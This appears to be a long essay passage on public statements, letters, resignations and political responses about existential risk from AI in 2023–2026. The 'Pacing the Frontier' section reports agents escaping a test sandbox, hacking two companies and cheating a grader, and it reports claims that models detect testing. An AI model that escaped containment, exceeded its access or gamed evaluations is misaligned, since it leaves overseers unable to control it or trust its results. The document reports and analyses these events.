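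*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026) has a wider coalition behind it than any earlier statement. Its website displays the logos of 42 organisations, including the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. Groups that campaign mainly about the danger of very capable systems, such as Pause AI and ControlAI, are in the minority. The Future of Life Institute's summary describes a choice between replacing people in more and more roles, which would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions", and building AI that protects dignity and liberty. A teachers' union can endorse the second option without having a view on whether AI might kill everyone.

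An organisation's endorsement is also a different kind of evidence from a scientist's signature. A union with a million members adds one name to the list, and its leaders may have decided without asking the members. Its endorsement probably carries more political weight than a thousand individual signatures, because unions and churches can mobilise voters.

In July 2026 the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War brought more than 200 people to Castel Gandolfo, the papal summer residence near Rome, for three days of talks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humanity* (Dumont, 2026) reports that the speakers included Ressa, her fellow peace laureate Muhammad Yunus and Agnès Callamard, the head of Amnesty International. Karen Hallberg, a physicist and president of the Pugwash Conferences on disarmament, said that one of the greatest dangers was letting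 algorithms into the command and control of nuclear weapons. An AI that misread satellite images could contribute to an irreversible decision.

The danger Hallberg describes could kill a large part of humanity even if AI had no goals of its own. It is closer to the danger from Wiener's machine, which learned from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. Dumont found the speakers agreed that people should set limits before abuses got out of control, but should not fear AI itself.

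Employees of AI companies also organised over military uses of AI earlier in 2026. The American defence department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the department use its AI for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI then signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist the same pressure, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. That letter was about what governments do with AI that works as intended. "We Must Act Now", the economists' statement of July 2026, dealt with jobs and living standards.

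### Pacing the Frontier

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment. The agents reached the open internet and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026)). Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test was graded and cheat on it.

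A week after the disclosure, employees of nearly a dozen companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" of progress accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Because competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and forms of oversight that would let the world "deliberately pace" AI research done by AI.

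The employees' open letter asked only for the ability to slow down, in case it became necessary, but many news reports made it sound like a demand to slow down at once. Gold (2026) was headlined *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* later said the employees had urged Washington to coordinate a global slowdown. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as TheZvi, pointed out the letter's narrower request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He thought the employees had deliberately limited their request and chosen not to spell out the existential threats. Both choices let people sign who were unsure how large the danger was or whether it was time to act.

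The letter had 1,171 names at an early count, 1,224 the next day, and 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. Even the highest figure is a small share of the companies' combined staff. The seniority of the signatories sets the letter apart from earlier ones. Of the first 20 names on the site, eight worked at Anthropic, four at Google or Google DeepMind, four at OpenAI or its foundation, three at Meta and one at the newer company Thinking Machines. They included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down* reported that Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, also signed.

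Many signatories were taking a position that their employers shared. Anthropic's chief executive signed the letter, and the company endorsed it the same day. Anthropic had already said in June that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt dangerous work (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). OpenAI said it agreed too, although Altman did not sign (The Standard, *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*).

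Signing probably took more courage at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg argued in The Wall Street Journal that superintelligence should not be "restricted to a few institutions", and was surprised that public discussion was "so filled with doom", as Semafor reported. Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the letter and written beside his name that rapid progress would lead to "unprecedented social and safety risks". Dawn Song, who had signed the 2023 statement as an academic, signed the letter as a vice-president at Meta.

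Seventy-six signatories added personal comments, some far blunter than the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer who had spent three years testing what AI can do, called the recent pace "a shock". John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge", the same reason the Center for AI Safety had given for its one-sentence statement in 2023. He also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government.

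### Coxon's resignation and the filmed interviews

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and explained why on the social network X. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He said that executives chose milder words for the press, but that he had heard them express fear in private. The post had more than 115 million views by the next day.

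Two of Anthropic's senior safety researchers publicly agreed with him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but that it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable systems, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned (Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)).

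Hubinger's estimate was for the next ten years, but the Los Angeles Times summarised it as a greater than 10% chance "this decade", which would leave only about four years. NDTV quoted him as adding that the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about a superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. His estimate is still far more alarming than the median of 10% in the latest AI Impacts survey, because the survey figure covered permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and had no time limit.

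Coxon and Marks were describing what their colleagues think, which nobody outside the companies can check. Their accounts agree with each other, though, and Axios reported that dozens of people at the companies had sounded "increasingly spooked" for months. Other pioneers also gave warnings. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who had written an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei in 2016, now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". But these views may not be typical of people at the companies, because those who fear AI are more likely to take a job in safety and to speak up when a colleague resigns over it.

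Critics said that such warnings advertise the product. Coxon's answer, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the day after he resigned, was that he had left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained if the company's value rose. He still owned equity in OpenAI, a former employer. This weakens his answer somewhat, but it is hard to see how he could have expected to profit from saying publicly that OpenAI was gambling with people's lives.

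He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His evidence was mostly about how hard the models had become to supervise. He said they recognise when somebody is testing them and reason about it, so good behaviour in a test is a poor guide to how they will behave elsewhere. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving what models can do, a stronger measure than anything in *Pacing the Frontier*.

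Fortune (2026) counted at least five notable safety-motivated departures or mass statements at the leading companies since 2023, including Coxon's. About a week before Coxon left, Jon Benton had left Anthropic, complaining that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety". Earlier departures had mostly led to arguments between a former employee and a company, but this time current senior employees agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs.

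Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, then released filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes what they said. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Kokotajlo thought that a superintelligence would have almost godlike power and that probably nobody would control it.

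Nanda and Kokotajlo had both signed "A Right to Warn" two years earlier, so their concern was already public, and the interviews were more useful for the explanations people gave. Asked why he stayed at a company whose work he considered so dangerous, Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe his own work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, advised viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company paid her salary.

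Palisade acknowledged that its sample was not representative. It had approached people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams were over-represented. It had recorded 22 interviews and published 12 so far. The only person from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee who founded Palisade. The series therefore cannot establish what share of AI company staff are worried, but it shows that some well-informed people are willing to give very high estimates on camera under their own names.

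### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Four days after Coxon resigned, his former chief executive, Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving much faster since about that summer, mostly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. I. J. Good described this process in the 1960s, though today's version still involves people. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei wrote that a more capable group of agents with equally bad aims could have caused a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

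Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it, with the same access as employees, to check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. The evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*). Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democracies would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states, above all China. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two depend on other companies and governments.

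He had not signed the pause letter in 2023, and he still thought a pause would have "made little sense" then. "What would you do with the extra time?" he asked. He argued that the models of 2023 could not deceive people or carry out attacks to any serious degree, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He wrote that current models are a "gold mine" of evidence about what can go wrong, and that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

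This is a good argument about laboratory research, since safety research did grow quickly once there were capable systems to test. It is less convincing about rules and institutions, because governments and companies could have started setting up the outside auditors and new regulators that the pause letter asked for in 2023 without a dangerous model to study. Amodei's first step in 2026 was a version of outside auditing.

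*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the leaders of the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman promised that OpenAI would admit independent evaluators too. Elon Musk, who had signed the pause letter, wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay a step towards the "right path forward" and linked it to his own proposal for a body that would test new models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown (*From AI race to AI brakes*, Business Standard). Microsoft's Satya Nadella supported independent evaluators but did not want "a handful of entities" to control AI.

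The leaders agreed less about whether companies needed an exemption from competition law before they could coordinate on speed. Amodei believed they did. Altman did not think they had to wait for one, he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The question soon reached a court when chatbot subscribers sued the companies, alleging an illegal agreement.

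In an interview with CNN that weekend, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", but he refused to give a probability of extinction. He argued that a single number makes the future sound like "a roll of the dice", when the danger will be very low if people choose well and possibly higher than Hubinger's 10% if they don't (IBTimes' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*). That is a fair description of a risk that depends on human decisions, but it leaves out how likely he thinks companies and governments are to choose well.

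Irving, one of the people Palisade filmed, thought that Amodei's plan was too weak. He told Reuters that the companies exaggerate the coordination problem, since any of them could stop. The usual answer is that a company that stopped alone would lose its lead to a less careful rival and would then have no influence over the outcome. A short stop is evidently possible, though, since OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks after its agents misbehaved and still released the model that September.

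Amodei's idea of "pacing" always allowed companies to keep training models, as long as they take enough time to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so large. He asked for a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits that would prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. By contrast, the 134,015 people who signed the superintelligence statement had asked companies not to build superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe.

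## Politicians, religious leaders, business figures and celebrities

Before 2023, very few public figures without training in AI research publicly discussed existential risk from AI. The best-known exceptions were the physicist Stephen Hawking and the businessmen Elon Musk and Bill Gates, who all spoke about it in 2014 or early 2015.

### Hawking, Musk and Gates

Musk used the strongest language. In August 2014 he recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". At an MIT aerospace symposium that October, he guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and compared building it to "summoning the demon". He also said he increasingly favoured some national or international oversight.

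Hawking gave his most quoted warning to the BBC in December, when asked about the new software that helped him speak by predicting his next word. He said this simple kind of AI had been very useful, but full AI "could spell the end of the human race". His reason was essentially I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, and he added that people could not compete because biological evolution is slow. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the maker of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for a fairly long time.

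Gates was the mildest of the three. In a Reddit question session in January 2015, he wrote that machines would first take over many jobs, which should be good if people managed it well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He did not mention extinction, but he said he agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

Their remarks made headlines around the world and annoyed many people who worked on AI. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in November 2014 that AI was "a tool, not a threat". In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, gave its annual Luddite Award to AI "alarmists", including Hawking and Musk.

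Critics were right that none of the three did AI research, but Good and Bostrom had made the argument before them. Lack of training doesn't make the argument wrong, though it is a good reason not to count the three as independent witnesses.

Musk's later conduct gave people another reason to doubt him. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that when he signed the pause letter in March 2023, he was already setting up another AI company to compete with the ones he wanted to stop. That same month, Gates wrote that the danger of AI running out of control was no more urgent than it had been a few months earlier. Gates signed the Statement on AI Risk in May.

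### Why most others said nothing

Nobody seems to have surveyed public figures about why they have stayed silent, so any explanation relies on what a few politicians and campaigners have said. The best-supported explanation is that most public figures had never heard the argument. ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024. Its *Superintelligent AI* claims that most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligent AI or its risks, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, said much the same in California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*.

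ControlAI has an interest in saying this because it wants to give more briefings, but its results support the claim. It signed up 125 British parliamentarians in less than a year and a half, almost entirely by approaching people it did not know, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post on a forum for effective altruists. Politicians who sign after an unsolicited approach were probably not hiding a long-held fear.

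Politicians have also said they had more pressing concerns. President Barack Obama told WIRED in 2016 that his message to his national security team was "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world", and that they should worry about hostile hackers instead. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a British supporter of the 2025 superintelligence statement blamed "competing priorities" for the government's failure to introduce a promised AI bill.

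Obama's "yet" suggests that distance in time mattered too. Musk told American state governors in 2017 that people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street, because the danger seemed so "ethereal". This was his theory about other people rather than their own explanation.

Disagreement among experts has made some leaders more cautious, but there is little evidence that it silenced them. In October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Statement on AI Risk in a speech and then reassured his audience that "some experts think it will never happen at all". Pope Leo XIV took a similar line in his 2026 encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching. He wrote that on many specific questions the Church does not claim to have the final word and encourages honest debate among experts. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa quoted the passage in *Ватиканът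 събра водещи световни експерти по изкуствен интелект*.

Two other common explanations are conjecture. One is fear of ridicule. No well-known politician or celebrity appears to have admitted keeping quiet for this reason, although the Center for AI Safety thought people found the most severe risks hard to talk about. The ridicule was real, as the Luddite Award shows, and it has continued. When Leo asked technologists in November 2025 to build with moral discernment, the investor Marc Andreessen posted a mocking meme, then deleted it after other people in technology criticized him (Letters from Leo's *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*).

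The other conjecture is that politicians kept quiet because no organised group of voters was asking them to speak. This is plausible for the years before 2023. ControlAI also says that British lawmakers signed partly because of the thousands of messages its supporters sent, but it is a campaign group describing its own success.

### Why Prince Harry and Steve Bannon signed the same statement

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence attracted far more public figures from outside science than its earlier letters did. The table lists some of them.

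| Background | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Royalty | Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex |
| American conservative media | Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist; the broadcaster Glenn Beck |
| American security policy | Susan Rice, national security adviser to Obama; Mike Mullen, former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Irish politics | Mary Robinson, former president |
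| Business | Richard Branson, founder of the Virgin Group |
| Entertainment | The actors Stephen Fry and Joseph Gordon-Levitt; the musician will.i.am |
| Religion | Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar and papal adviser on AI |

Castanet reported that the organisers included Bannon and Beck to appeal to Trump's political movement, while his White House staff were trying to reduce limits on AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, hoped to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government stepped in. For that purpose a conservative broadcaster is more useful than another professor, because he reaches voters the president needs. Rice and Mullen could reassure people who see AI mainly as a contest with China. If all the politicians on the list had been Democrats, the White House could easily have dismissed it as partisan.

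Tegmark said earlier arguments had mostly been "the nerds versus the nerds" and that criticism had now gone "very mainstream". The list is good evidence that concern about superintelligence does not follow party lines, since Bannon and Rice agree on little else. It is weaker evidence that the public had become worried, because the institute looked for famous people from both sides and nobody knows how many of their followers agreed with them.

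Their comments also show they had different dangers in mind. Harry wrote that AI should "serve humanity, not replace it" and that there would be no second chance, which at least suggests a permanent loss. Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that imitates people, grooms children, turns everyone into "slop junkies" and makes money from advertising. None of these is an existential risk. He may have known more about that subject than most actors, because his wife, Tasha McCauley, had served on OpenAI's board. Robinson, in a separate endorsement of ControlAI, wanted an international agreement to keep AI from becoming "a runaway risk for people and planet". Will.i.am has used AI in his own music, so signing did not require being hostile to AI in general.

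### Members of parliament and Congress

ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* for British politicians first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority. It then asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

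The statement mentions extinction only in a correct report of what other people have said. The politicians themselves assert a danger to security and ask for regulation, which could stop well short of a ban. On its home page, ControlAI describes them as supporters of its campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI", below a call to prohibit superintelligence, but a politician could honestly sign the statement while opposing a prohibition. Fortune (2026) was closer to the text when it described a campaign for the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security.

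By 5 May 2026, ControlAI counted 125 supporters, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. A list it published that month roughly matches this count, naming 120 different people, with the Labour member Kim Johnson listed twice. The list includes 44 MPs (about 7% of the House of Commons), 44 members of the House of Lords and the 32 from the devolved legislatures. The MPs range from John McDonnell on the left of Labour to Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives. The members of the Lords include a former minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford.

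In September 2026 more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban on superintelligence. They wrote to the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, and the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI had drafted the bill, which defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to displace, circumvent or disable the human authorities (Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026)). Because this definition is about losing control of AI, people can accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

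Another Labour MP, Darren Jones, called for the United Nations to intervene. According to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, he argued that governments must step in whether or not AI companies' warnings are genuine. This is sensible for a politician who cannot judge the technical arguments, but it does not settle how drastic the intervention should be.

More than 30 Canadian lawmakers have signed the Canadian version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, which goes further than the British one by calling for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of Bloc Québécois MPs, so the number who considered the text individually may be smaller than the total.

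In early discussions in the US Congress, politicians easily turned extinction into a more familiar problem. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Richard Blumenthal quoted Sam Altman's old remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which was his own biggest nightmare. Two weeks later, Altman and Congressman Ted Lieu, who has a degree in computer science, signed the statement on extinction.

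In November 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders compared AI to a meteor heading for the planet and worried that people could lose control of a superintelligence. He and Congressman Greg Casar have since proposed a law to ban superintelligence. Among Republicans, Vice President J.D. Vance told AI companies, "if you're building Frankenstein, stop", according to Miotti's *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Vance's remark implies that the creation itself is the danger, but it doesn't go as far as supporting a ban. Trump posted in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, as quoted in the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

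### Pope Leo XIV

Under Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, the Vatican had already spoken of human extinction, but from weapons rather than from a superintelligence with goals of its own. According to Independent Catholic News, *Antiqua et nova* (January 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, applied the phrase "existential risk" to weapons that find and strike targets without direct human intervention, and warned that they could threaten the survival of "entire regions or even of humanity itself".

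Pope Leo XIV made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, presented in May 2026. He called for AI to be "disarmed", and said that in talks with industry leaders he had heard "very troubling voices" warn of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance (St. Louis Review's *Pope Leo XIV says AI must be ‘disarmed’ for humanity’s sake* (2026)). He also wanted strong regulation, and wanted developers to work for the common good, not for profit.

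On 30 October he spoke to AI experts at a meeting that the Vatican's bioethics academy and the Future of Life Institute had sponsored together, as Associated Press' *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* reported. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, made five points, and extinction was not one of them:

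- People can still choose AI's future, and may sometimes have to reject an application of it.
- Machines are tools and should not have rights or legal personhood.
- Decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human control.
- AI should serve the common good, especially people in need.
- The world needs institutions, above all international ones, that can put known ethical principles into practice.

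Stuart Russell, not the Pope, mentioned extinction at the event where both spoke. According to 24 Chasa, Russell said that leading developers themselves admit there is a high probability that everyone on Earth will die if they succeed in building superhuman machines.

Leo mostly means something different by human control than AI safety researchers do. He wants a responsible person to make the decision when a machine could kill somebody or put them on a list of suspects. A government could meet that demand with a law. Safety researchers worry that people will want to correct a system and be unable to, and no law would fix that once it had happened. Leo came closer to their concern when he told the experts that a reliable system is worth more than an extraordinarily powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. On another occasion he asked whether people would be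 able to control these machines or would become victims of their own inventions (TGCOM24's *Papa Leone XIV*).

The pope insisted that machines are "tools, not persons", in the English wording of Arab News' *Pope warns AI agents are ‘tools, not persons’*, to argue that the people who build a system must answer for the harm it does. He was not making the familiar objection that AI is harmless because it is only a tool.

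### Andy Burnham

Burnham gave his warning on 30 November 2026 to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister. His main subject was human control. He feared that AI would soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, in ways that people could not fully understand or be sure of controlling. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* quotes him calling on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

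Burnham relied on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models. Its experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham said the result could be "significant harm". He also talked about present dangers, including a cyberattack using AI tools that had forced Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline the week before.

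In the remarks published by his office and the news agencies, Burnham described the same process that worries safety researchers and treated it as close, but he did not mention extinction or say that a loss of control would be permanent. Three years earlier, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) had listed "losing control of AI completely" among the most extreme risks, the week after telling the public that it was nothing to lose sleep over.

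Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July, according to Head Topics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*. He added that it was not all doom and he did not want to be alarmist. Sunak also said in 2023 that he did not want to be alarmist, but he quoted the scientists' warning about extinction in the same speech.

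## Why people signed, declined or signed opposing statements

People often sign public statements that they only partly agree with. In spring 2023, Struckman and Kupiec, the two MIT students who studied the pause letter, asked some of its earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public email addresses and nearly every early signatory with a connection to MIT, 143 people in all. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signatories, and people without time for an interview could fill in a form.

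Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that the organisers described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

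Most of these signatories wanted the letter to draw attention, though from different people. Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said AI was too important to leave to the free market. Baeza-Yates saw that the famous names at the top would make it news. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics in Bristol, hoped to reach regulators, who he thought could make a difference that a thousand signatures could not. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. An executive who wants to slow down can point to it when shareholders complain. A few signatories wanted the pause itself, including a software developer who thought it would give humanity more time to prepare.

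They worried mostly about the present or the near future. Job losses came up in most of the interviews. Phillip Isola of MIT worried most about weapons, and others about false information, emotional attachment to chatbots and the growing power of a few companies. Still, the signatures reflected shared concerns, as everyone the students heard from thought companies were developing AI too fast and nobody wanted to leave it entirely to the market.

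MIT News quotes WIRED's summary of the study, that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". The word "looming" leaves open how many worried about a more distant threat. Vardi told the students that doomsday was not upon us, but he declined to say whether it was coming. A researcher who put the chance of eventual extinction at 5%, the median in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, could have said the same. Struckman and Kupiec found out what moved people to sign but did not ask them for probabilities.

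About a quarter of the people the students contacted replied, and the students admit that their sample is small and biased. They did not seek out people who had refused to sign, and they write "almost none" and "a large majority" without giving counts. Timing may be the bigger problem. Most of the interviews took place three to six weeks after the letter came out, when no company had paused and critics had attacked nearly every part of it, so signatories could easily say they had never expected a pause. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk said this in June, adding that he had only wanted to go on record. But this cannot all have been hindsight, because Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, had guessed in March that the people behind the letter probably meant it as a conversation starter.

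The findings also apply only to the pause letter. People can sign a long letter while agreeing with one paragraph and ignoring the rest, which is harder with a single sentence about extinction. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement that May, called it a "coming out" for some industry leaders. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers" (Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*).

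### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Winfield was angry about the low pay and poor treatment of the people who filter disturbing content for technology companies. The pause letter's four best-known critics, including Timnit Gebru, were angry about this too, and accused the letter's organisers of ignoring it. The four had written "Stochastic Parrots", the 2021 paper on language models that the letter cited. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, published their reply three days after the letter appeared.

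In that reply (DAIR, 2023), they listed harms that were already happening: companies exploiting workers and taking data without permission, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They thought it dangerous to be distracted by "a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse", and blamed the distraction on longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh heavily in what people do now. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", because people who think of software as a mind trust it too much and blame it for harm a company caused. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their products do.

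The four critics' accusation goes a little too far. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and they welcomed its proposal for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic. Their point about blame is good, but people who fear extinction can accept it, because a machine can do harm without having a mind, as in Norbert Wiener's example of the bottle factory.

Other critics made the argument about attention more directly. Sarah Myers West, who directs a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*). Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of "Stochastic Parrots", told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's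 AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which brings investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them.

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, holds a milder position. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks superintelligence gets too much attention while existing models already need rules. This position is hard to reject outright because it is only about how much attention each problem should get.

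*Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the journal's editorial, relies on the standard risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. The rule is a good answer to anyone who dismisses extinction as hypothetical, but it does not help a regulator with ten staff decide how many of them should work on the risk.

Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from AI's present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence.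 Others read about present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of The New York Times. Participants then rated several possible outcomes of AI.

The table shows how far the headlines about existential risk moved the average rating, compared with the control group.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
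|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years | 1–10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | 1–10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Distraction would appear as negative numbers in the lower three rows, and only one number there is negative. It is the largest change in the table, but it just missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. It also did not recur in the bigger third study, so it was probably chance. Only the two increases in the top row and the 0.18 in the first study were clearly significant after the correction. The 0.18 means that reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms.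 Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

The experiments are good evidence that alarming headlines do not make ordinary readers care less about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about what the critics feared most, because participants could rate every danger highly, whereas ministers and funders must divide limited time and money. The participants had also read only five headlines, whereas the public had been hearing about AI and extinction for a year. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly concludes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites researchers who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms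 less visible.

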